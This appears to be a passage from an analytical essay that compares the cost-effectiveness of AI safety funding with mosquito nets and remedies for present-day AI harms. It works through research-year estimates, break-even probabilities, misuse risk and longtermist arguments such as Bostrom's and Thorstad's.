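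The formula depends on the ratio of new effort to old, so making everyone equally more productive leaves the ratio unchanged. The only lasting difference is that the field spends a third more. The result changes if AI allows research that people couldn't do at all, or if a donor uses AI before others do. Money can also go to computing when qualified people are scarce. In May 2026 hardly anyone seems to have been developing ways to spend more than $100 million on computing for mathematics useful for safety, so an early donor there might not yet face steeply diminishing returns. But the same AI could help developers reach dangerous systems sooner, leaving safety researchers less time to use what they find.

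### Counting research years

Another approach is to measure the research a programme produces, without estimating how much that research reduces risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compared its programmes by the number of quality-adjusted research years they produced. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI resist inputs designed to fool it). Other work counts for more or less. For example, an hour of a professor's work counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's work counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour.

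The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) starts with a hypothetical programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers. Each has a 60-year career and, because of the programme, becomes 1 percentage point more likely to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. The programme therefore adds 0.6 relevant research years per person and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

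Estimates for real programmes need more steps. The Center held a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, for $5,200. Counting only costs and participants gives an estimate of 34,000 research years per $1 million. Weighting professors more heavily raises that to 77,000, and allowing for the topics people work on raises it to 394,000. Accounting for people who become less productive or leave the field, and giving less weight to later research, lowers it to 29,000.

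| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, for students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, for students | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
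| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The Center estimated that the social gains a research year for about $35, which is hard to believe. It counted roughly everyone who stayed more than five minutes and assumed that the event very slightly influenced their later choice of topics. Over many long careers, that adds up to 150 years of research. The Center estimated such effects by asking practitioners and adjusting their answers, and acknowledged that this was not a robust way to estimate something so important. It suggested comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't take part.

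The weight given to each topic also has a large effect. Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI system and that a particular input triggers. The Center counted research on them as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which is partly why one scientist's year produces 84 research years in its estimate. The Center also imagined a prize like its trojan challenge, but with $15,000 less in awards and focused on keeping AI from seeking power, which it thought more relevant. The result rose from 390 research years per $1 million to 9,900.

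Estimates also depend on when the research is done. The Center valued research 20% less for each year of delay, reasoning that early work can shape a small field. At that rate, one research year now is worth about six research years eight years from now, when today's undergraduates might be finishing their PhDs. Someone who expects more advanced AI to make research 20% more useful each year would value a research year now at only 0.23 of one then. The value of a future research year differs about 26-fold between these two views, which could change whether programmes for students or for professionals rank higher.

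The Center did not link research years to risk because that would require strong assumptions. The link depends on how many research years it takes to remove a basis point of risk, and nobody has an estimate of that number. At 170 research years per $1 million, $460 million in funding for scientists would produce about 78,000 research years. If that many remove a basis point, funding scientists just meets Grilo's median. If it takes ten times as many, the cost is $4.6 billion per basis point. Counting research years also leaves out any contribution from politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, whose decisions might matter more than the research.

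### Projects that fail or do harm

A single figure for risk removed hides the chance that a project does nothing or makes matters worse. Rethink Priorities (2023) separated these possibilities in twelve invented scenarios for a $100 million project:

> Expected reduction = P(effect) × [P(good) × benefit − P(bad) × harm]

P(good) is the chance that an effect, if there is one, lowers the risk, and P(bad) is the chance that it raises the risk. The harm was 10% to 60% as large as the benefit of a success in most scenarios, and up to 100% as large in the rest. The last column below counts everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years, including people not yet born.

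| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion, if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
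| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

In scenario 3, the project has about a 40% chance of raising the risk (0.9 × 0.45). Its expected value is still positive because a failure adds less risk than a success removes. If a success removes 2 basis points of risk per $1 billion and a failure adds 0.6, the expected reduction is 0.75 basis points per $1 billion. Raising the chance that an effect is good to 90%, as in scenario 4, roughly doubles the expected reduction.

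The limit on harm is a generous assumption. If a failure did as much harm as a success does good, scenario 3 would lose about three quarters of its value, and if a failure did more than 1.22 times that much harm, the project would do more harm than good on average. Work on AI safety could plausibly cause harm on that scale, for example by speeding up AI.

Rethink Priorities considered scenarios 10 to 12 implausible. It estimated that mosquito nets save about 19 healthy years per $1,000, which is more than in scenario 1 and about a tenth as many as in scenario 4. It treated differences smaller than tenfold as too uncertain to rank one cause above another. Every scenario also assumes how much risk a success removes, so the scenarios don't show that safety work is more cost-effective than mosquito nets.

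Rethink Priorities tested how much a donor's attitude to harm matters by modelling a donor who puts extra weight on the chance that their money achieves nothing or makes things worse. With even slight aversion to these outcomes, all the scenarios with a 45% chance of harmful effects became worse than doing nothing. Scenario 4 kept a positive value but lost its advantage over mosquito nets.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

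An estimate can be wrong because of a simple mistake in one input. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group told him that its 2022 estimate was actually 25%. Correcting this input alone raises the expected benefit about 33-fold.

Noise like this affects a ranking even when estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. A donor who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that was overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse, and Zhang had it in mind when he lowered the benefit he expected from his unnamed project.

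In 2011 Karnofsky argued on GiveWell's blog that donors should therefore not take expected-value estimates literally. They should begin with a prior, meaning what they would expect of a project before seeing its estimate, and move away from it only as far as the quality of the estimate justifies. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is:

> Adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

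> w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose a donor expects a typical project to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 3. One project has an estimate of 10, with an error of 10. Its weight w is 9 ÷ (9 + 100), or about 0.08, and its adjusted estimate is 1.7. A second project has an estimate of 1,000, with an error of 1,000. Its weight is about 0.000009, and its adjusted estimate is 1.01. The second project ends up slightly behind the first, even though its original estimate was 100 times higher, because its error was also 100 times larger.

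That is a strong argument against simply funding the project with the highest estimate, but it depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. If the prior is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, a project that does 1,000 units of good is practically impossible, so almost no evidence could establish that one exists. But the cost-effectiveness of charitable projects seems to vary by large factors. A donor who believes this can apply the same formula to the logarithms of the values. If the prior is centred on 1 and both the prior and the error have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to a median of about 32. The mean, which an expected-value calculation needs, is about 120.

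Choosing the centre of the prior is just as difficult. Suppose the error in Grilo's median of $580 per life is a factor of 100, and the prior still has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A prior centred on $5,000 per life, about the cost of saving one with mosquito nets, gives an adjusted central estimate of $3,200. But nets are among the best projects charity researchers have found after years of looking, so an ordinary project should cost more per life saved. Centring the prior on $50,000 raises the adjusted estimate to about $20,500. No data settle which centre is right for AI safety.

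A donor can also shrink an estimate twice by accident. Zhang had already allowed for his own optimism before his figure was included in a median, and someone who gives AI safety work a 1% chance of succeeding may have chosen that number because most ambitious projects fail. Applying the full formula to either figure would count the same doubt again. The adjustment is most useful for an estimate like the NeurIPS social's 29,000 research years per $1 million, which is the product of several rough guesses and hasn't yet been checked for plausibility.

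## At what probability the ranking changes

Suppose that transformative AI, if it arrives, has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, and that $1 billion of safety work removes 1% of this risk. These are round numbers, and they count only present lives (giving weight to future people would make the loss larger). If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within the period, the work saves this many lives in expectation:

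> 0.10 × 0.05 × 5 billion × 0.01 = 250,000

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, saving a life costs $4,000. At 1%, the same work saves a tenth as many people, so saving a life costs $40,000. At 50%, it costs $800.

Whether $4,000 is a good price depends on what else the money could do. Setting the cost per life equal to that of a rival use, the benchmark, gives the break-even probability:

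> P* = cost ÷ (benchmark cost per life × P(catastrophe given transformative AI) × share removed × deaths)

P*, the probability of transformative AI at which the ranking changes, is $1 billion ÷ ($5,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 5 billion), or 8%, if the alternative saves a life for $5,000. It is 0.8% if the alternative costs $50,000 per life saved. So someone who gives transformative AI a 3% chance should rank safety work below the $5,000 alternative and above the $50,000 one.

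### A tenfold error in tractability

If $1 billion removes only 0.1% of the risk, saving a life at a 10% chance of arrival costs $40,000 instead of $4,000, and the $5,000 remedy is much cheaper. The person at 3% now prefers the $50,000 remedy, because the break-even probability against it has risen to 8%.

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Break-even chance of arrival against $5,000 per life | Against $50,000 per life |
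|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 8% |
| 0.01% | None, even if arrival is certain | 80% |

Because the quantities multiply, a tenfold error in tractability matters as much as a tenfold error in the probability of arrival, and it is easier to make. The modest range of probabilities, from 1% to 20%, spans a factor of 20. The costs per basis point in the previous section run from $1 million to $100 billion, a factor of 100,000, although part of that spread comes from disagreement about the total risk. The example here works out at $2 billion per basis point. A donor who spends a month on forecasts and lowers the probability of arrival from 10% to 7% raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,700. A month spent finding out whether a research programme achieves anything could easily change that cost more.

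A donor who thinks shares of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely should use their mean, 0.55%. Saving a life then costs about $7,300 if the chance of arrival is 10%. The cost falls to $5,000, the same as the remedy, if the chance is 14.5%.

Probability and tractability may not be independent, either. Evidence that transformative AI is coming sooner raises the probability that it arrives within the decade, but it also means researchers have less time. If the probability doubles to 20% and the share of the risk removed halves, saving a life still costs $4,000.

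### Choosing the rival

The $5,000 benchmark is close to what the best global health charities achieve. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives average costs per life saved, for grants made from 2022 to 2024, of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for mosquito nets. In the original example, the break-even probability is 11.4% when compared with vitamin A supplements and 7.3% when compared with mosquito nets.

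These figures treat all lives alike, but most people killed by malaria are children under five, while a global catastrophe would kill people of every age. The average loss of 32.5 years in Lewis is the world's life expectancy, 70.5, minus its mean age. By the same crude method, a two-year-old saved from malaria gains 68.5 years. Counting years instead of lives therefore roughly doubles the break-even probability, from 8% to 17%.

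The size of the budget, by contrast, may well lower the break-even probability. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million of grants in 2025 and projects that the 2026 total will approach or exceed $1 billion. The example's $1 billion would therefore roughly double a year's grants, and the additional programmes might well cost more per life saved than the current ones. As a rough check, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient had previously committed a little over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in a decade and believes, based on GiveWell's estimates, that this saved more than 100,000 lives. That is roughly $10,000 per life, which is perhaps high because some grants aim to improve lives rather than save them. At $10,000 per life, the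 break-even probability falls to 4%.

For a donor who can fund anything, mosquito nets are the right comparison for AI safety research. But nets don't remedy any AI harm, so comparing safety research with them can't show whether catastrophe should rank above the harm that AI does today. Safety research and chatbot improvements might both be worse value than nets, and one of them would still be better than the other. The fair way to rank them is to compare safety research with the best available remedy for present-day AI harm. Nobody would deliberately fund an average remedy, and comparing a carefully chosen safety grant with an average anti-fraud programme would bias the result towards safety.

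Nobody knows what the best remedy costs. If ChatGPT causes 700 suicides a year, as in the earlier example, a $10 million improvement that prevented them for a year would cost about $14,000 per life saved, and the break-even probability would be 2.8%. The same improvement may save nobody if ChatGPT causes no suicides.

Warning fraud victims looks much less competitive. At the invented cost used earlier, ten cents per dollar of loss averted, and $11.8 million per statistical life, averting losses equivalent to one death costs about $1.2 million. Safety work therefore ranks higher if transformative AI has more than about a 0.03% chance of arriving. If safety work were ten times less effective, the threshold would be about 0.3%. Almost everyone who calls the probability modest would therefore rank catastrophe above fraud, if they accept converting money into lives, but they could rank it either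 above or below chatbots.

### Catastrophes that don't need transformative AI

The calculation so far includes benefits from safety work only if transformative AI arrives. But someone could use a current AI system to help cause an epidemic or a large cyberattack, and some safety work would prevent that too.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

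An AI model that does well on tests may not help someone in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it completed the three main tasks. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

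I would not lower it much further on this evidence. Only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested models from mid-2025. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't easily learn from instructions. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build an explosive, but he was one determined person, and the trial tested novices in biology rather than chemistry.

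GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* expresses this kind of risk as an expected loss. If AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the other steps in an attack also gave worrying results, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, though the estimate is highly uncertain.

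Suppose the $1 billion in the example also prevents a tenth of those deaths for ten years, or 10,000 in total. At a 10% chance of transformative AI, this adds little to the 250,000 lives the work already saves. At 1%, it lowers the cost per life saved from $40,000 to about $28,600. The break-even probability falls only from 8% to 7.6% against the $5,000 remedy, but it halves from 0.8% to 0.4% against the $50,000 remedy. Counting misuse of present systems therefore affects the comparison most for people who think transformative AI is very unlikely.

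The risk from misuse may also be unusually easy to reduce. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. These policies would remove about two thirds of the risk, far more than the 1% in the example, but this is a forecast of their effect and doesn't include their cost.

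The sum can include cyberattacks in the same way. At $11.8 million per statistical life, an attack that caused $100 billion of damage would count as about 8,500 deaths, plus anyone who died because a hospital lost power.

With these cases included, some work is hard to place on one side of the comparison. Stopping people from misusing a chatbot is work on a present system, but it may also prevent a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the ordinary harms of present AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a society flooded with false information might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is, so a donor can't yet include it in an expected-value calculation. If a project does several kinds of good, adding up all its expected benefits is simpler than deciding which cause it belongs to.

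### Splitting the money

A small donor is right to use the break-even probability to pick one side and give it all the money, because the gift barely affects the value of the next dollar. A large funder will usually do better by dividing its money between the two sides, because returns fall as spending rises.

Suppose the safety field already spends $500 million and, at a 10% chance of transformative AI, the next life it saves costs $4,000. Suppose also that this cost rises in proportion to total spending, as it does under logarithmic returns, while the rival saves lives at a steady $5,000. When safety spending reaches $625 million, the next life there also costs $5,000, so a funder with $1 billion should give $125 million to safety work and $875 million to the rival.

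| Chance of transformative AI | Cost of the next life before the gift | To safety work | To the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8,000 | $0 | $1 billion |
| 10% | $4,000 | $125 million | $875 million |
| 20% | $2,000 | $750 million | $250 million |

Below 8%, this funder still gives safety work nothing. Above 8%, safety work's share grows gradually, so two funders who disagree about the probability may disagree only about how much to give. If the rival's costs also rise with spending, the split is even less extreme.

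Coefficient Giving does something like this within global health. According to GiveWell, Coefficient now estimates that the least cost-effective grants it would accept are about equally good whether they come from GiveWell's recommendations or from its own global health programmes. Between AI and global health, the evidence available to outsiders shows only that both budgets are growing. In September 2026, Coefficient announced that it was urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity and also expanding its global health giving. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it says it expects the difficulty in global health to be finding enough concrete plans to fund and people to carry them out. If good plans run out in one area, the next dollar there achieves less, and more of the money should go to the other.

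Many funders can't divide their money this way. GiveWell reserves donations to its Top Charities Fund for specific programmes run by its top charities, so none of that money can pay for AI research. An FBI team that warns fraud victims can't spend its budget on AI alignment, so even if safety research saves more lives per dollar, that is no reason for the team to stop. The team needs to know which fraud programme works best. The overall ranking is useful to the people above the team who set several budgets at once, and to donors who haven't yet committed their money.

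Since October 2026, when Coefficient Giving receives shares from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, its standard practice has been to donate them immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets. It does this regardless of what the next safety grant might have achieved.

### Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

The division above assumes that giving to safety work does not change how much other people spend on the rival. Critics doubt this because they think talk of catastrophe draws attention, and eventually money and laws, away from people AI is already harming.

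A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that fearmongering "narratives about existential risks are not constructive", while serious discussion of actual risks is. A UK House of Lords committee likewise called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds that the countries treating extinction as the most important risk are mostly rich, and that doing so can hide harm already under way in poorer countries.

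*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this distraction is supposed to happen. Talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful and attracts investment. It gives technology executives, who prefer to regulate themselves, a leading role in policy debates. Companies can then steer discussion toward future systems and away from their current products, and politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

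Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these steps. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction, and they point out that executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. As for legislation, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased or abusive material out of training data might help with present harms but do nothing about existential risk.

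Their examples rule out the most extreme version of the complaint, that lawmakers ignore present harms altogether, but they can't show how many more laws on present harms would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

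- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every study asked all three questions.

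The existential headlines did affect people. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction argument predicts that concern about immediate harms should fall at the same time, but on most measures it didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 (Study 1) | Up 0.12 |
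| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 (Study 2) | Up 0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 (Study 2) | Up 0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the critics, is just short of significance (adjusted P = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, did not replicate it. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for impact in Study 3 is about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely among people like those in Study 3. But Study 3's participants were all American, and half of Study 2's were British, so a real effect in the UK remains possible.

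Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, tested messages on the public and reached a compatible conclusion. They found that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise concern about AI, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

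A foundation has to divide a limited budget between the two kinds of harm, whereas a participant in an experiment can rate both nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after a few headlines, not after years of news coverage, and their participants don't choose which bills a committee debates or which subjects new researchers study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A more relevant experiment would give grant-makers a fixed budget, show a random half of them material about extinction, and compare how the two halves divide the money.

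Until somebody runs one, a donor can at least work out how much crowding out would matter. Suppose each dollar of safety work draws 20 cents of other people's money away from the remedy that saves a life for $5,000. Spending $1 billion on safety then draws away $200 million that would have saved 40,000 lives, and the break-even probability rises from 8% to 9.6%. If each dollar drew away a full dollar, the break-even would be 16%. That could change the decision of someone who puts the chance of transformative AI at 10%, but the break-even would rise much more, from 8% to 80%, if safety work were ten times less effective than the donor assumed.

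## Future generations and very small probabilities

The break-even probabilities so far count only people who would die in the catastrophe. Some philosophers also count everyone who would otherwise have been born. They usually hold the total view, on which an extra happy life makes the world better by as much as that life is worth. On this view, the loss can become so large that the probability of transformative AI almost stops mattering. Anyone who rejects the total view can still use the earlier argument, which counts only people alive today.

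In the best-known calculation, from 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation. Bostrom called this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and conscious software.

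In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make a similar estimate for AI. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion would then lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, and each $100 by 1 in a trillion.

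| Estimate | Expected future people | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| Mosquito nets, for comparison | None counted | 0.025 |

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion people living per century. Even on this estimate, AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bed nets if the risk of extinction from AI is 1 in 1,000, and it does as much good as nets if the risk is 1 in 4 million. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction once it arrives, the break-even probability of arrival is 1 in 200,000. A donor who puts the probability of arrival at 1% and one who puts it at 20% would therefore both favor AI work.

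The main estimate is so high because it is an average dominated by unlikely futures with enormous populations. A one-in-10,000 chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected number, while a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill describe inputs on which their case fails. If there are 10¹⁴ future people, the AI risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bed nets. They consider this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that the point is contentious.

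### If the risk never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, and disputes the size of the future. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and extinction ends all value. People who survive this century get its value, and then have a chance of 1 − r of getting the next century's value too, and so on:

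> Value of surviving this century = v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to five centuries' worth of value, and at 1% it comes to a hundred. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by fr:

> Gain = fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds 1 point to the chance of getting 50. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

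AI is one of several dangers that make up r, so a donor to AI safety needs a slightly different result. Lowering the total risk by a fixed amount d is worth d × v/r, which is smaller when the total risk is high. Suppose v is ten billion lives and r is 20%. Surviving this century is then worth 50 billion lives, and Greaves and MacAskill's $100 saves 0.05 of a life. That is twice as many lives as the same money would save through mosquito nets, rather than 4,000 times as many. If r is 1%, the $100 saves one life, 40 times as many as nets. People who stress how many things could wipe out humanity therefore weaken the case for working on any one of them, unless they also think the danger will pass.

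Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If each century's value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, but nearly 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. If every century instead has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is worth only five ninths of a century when the risk is 20%.

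### The time of perils

The assumption that best restores the large numbers is that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view the risk is high now, because technology has outrun our ability to manage it, but will fall to a very low level if we get through the next few centuries. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk per century afterwards is r₂, cutting this century's risk is worth roughly:

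> f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v/r₂

The first two terms are the extra chance of surviving this century, the third is the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones, and the last is the value of the safe future. Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut, when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, are:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
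| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to be short and the later safety has to be nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily risk all year. The first should try hard to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) presents models for Rethink Priorities in which the future is worth 110 million times as much with a time of perils and rapidly growing value as with constant risk and constant value.

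Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that the risk would fall as humanity became wiser, but Thorstad finds few details in their accounts of how that would happen or how much safer it would make us. He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, though each country has a reason to leave that spending to others.

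Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting one well-run authority in charge of managing every other danger. Many people who worry about AI expect something like this. If they are right, the date of transformative AI determines how long the dangerous period lasts. A donor who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years can still expect it within a century or two, which keeps N small. Someone who thinks it is many centuries away, or impossible, needs another reason to believe that the risk will fall.

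### Three corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all of them. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ is larger than it looks because it applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century can't be more than about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, is roughly 90,000 times higher. People alive now can reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they can do little about the rest.

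Another mistake is to leave out background risk, meaning every danger that the project doesn't address. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction by pandemic by 1%. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. With a background risk of 1% instead of 20%, that range falls to between $1,800 and $5,000, still far more than the roughly $100 that the best global health charities spend to gain a year of life.

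The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Such long projections could easily be wrong, since technology might make raising children easier or groups with large families might come to predominate. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt both possibilities, but he only has to show that a population permanently near the Earth's limit is unlikely.

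These numbers can go straight into the previous section's example, in which transformative AI has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and the rival saves a life for $5,000:

| What the catastrophe costs | Lives | Break-even chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 5 billion | 8% |
| Extinction, counting only people now alive | 8 billion | 5% |
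| Extinction, with Geruso and Spears's highest projection | 38 billion | 1.1% |
| Extinction, with a constant 20% risk per century | 50 billion | 0.8% |
| Extinction, with a constant 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 0.04% |
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 0.0004% |
| Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 0.000004% |

Counting future people lowers the break-even probability nearly fivefold compared with counting only those now alive, even with Geruso and Spears's projection, the smallest future in the table. A donor whose probability is 3% would switch from mosquito nets to AI safety. If tractability had been overestimated tenfold, that donor would switch back under Geruso and Spears's projection, but not with Bostrom's number.

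### The reply to Thorstad

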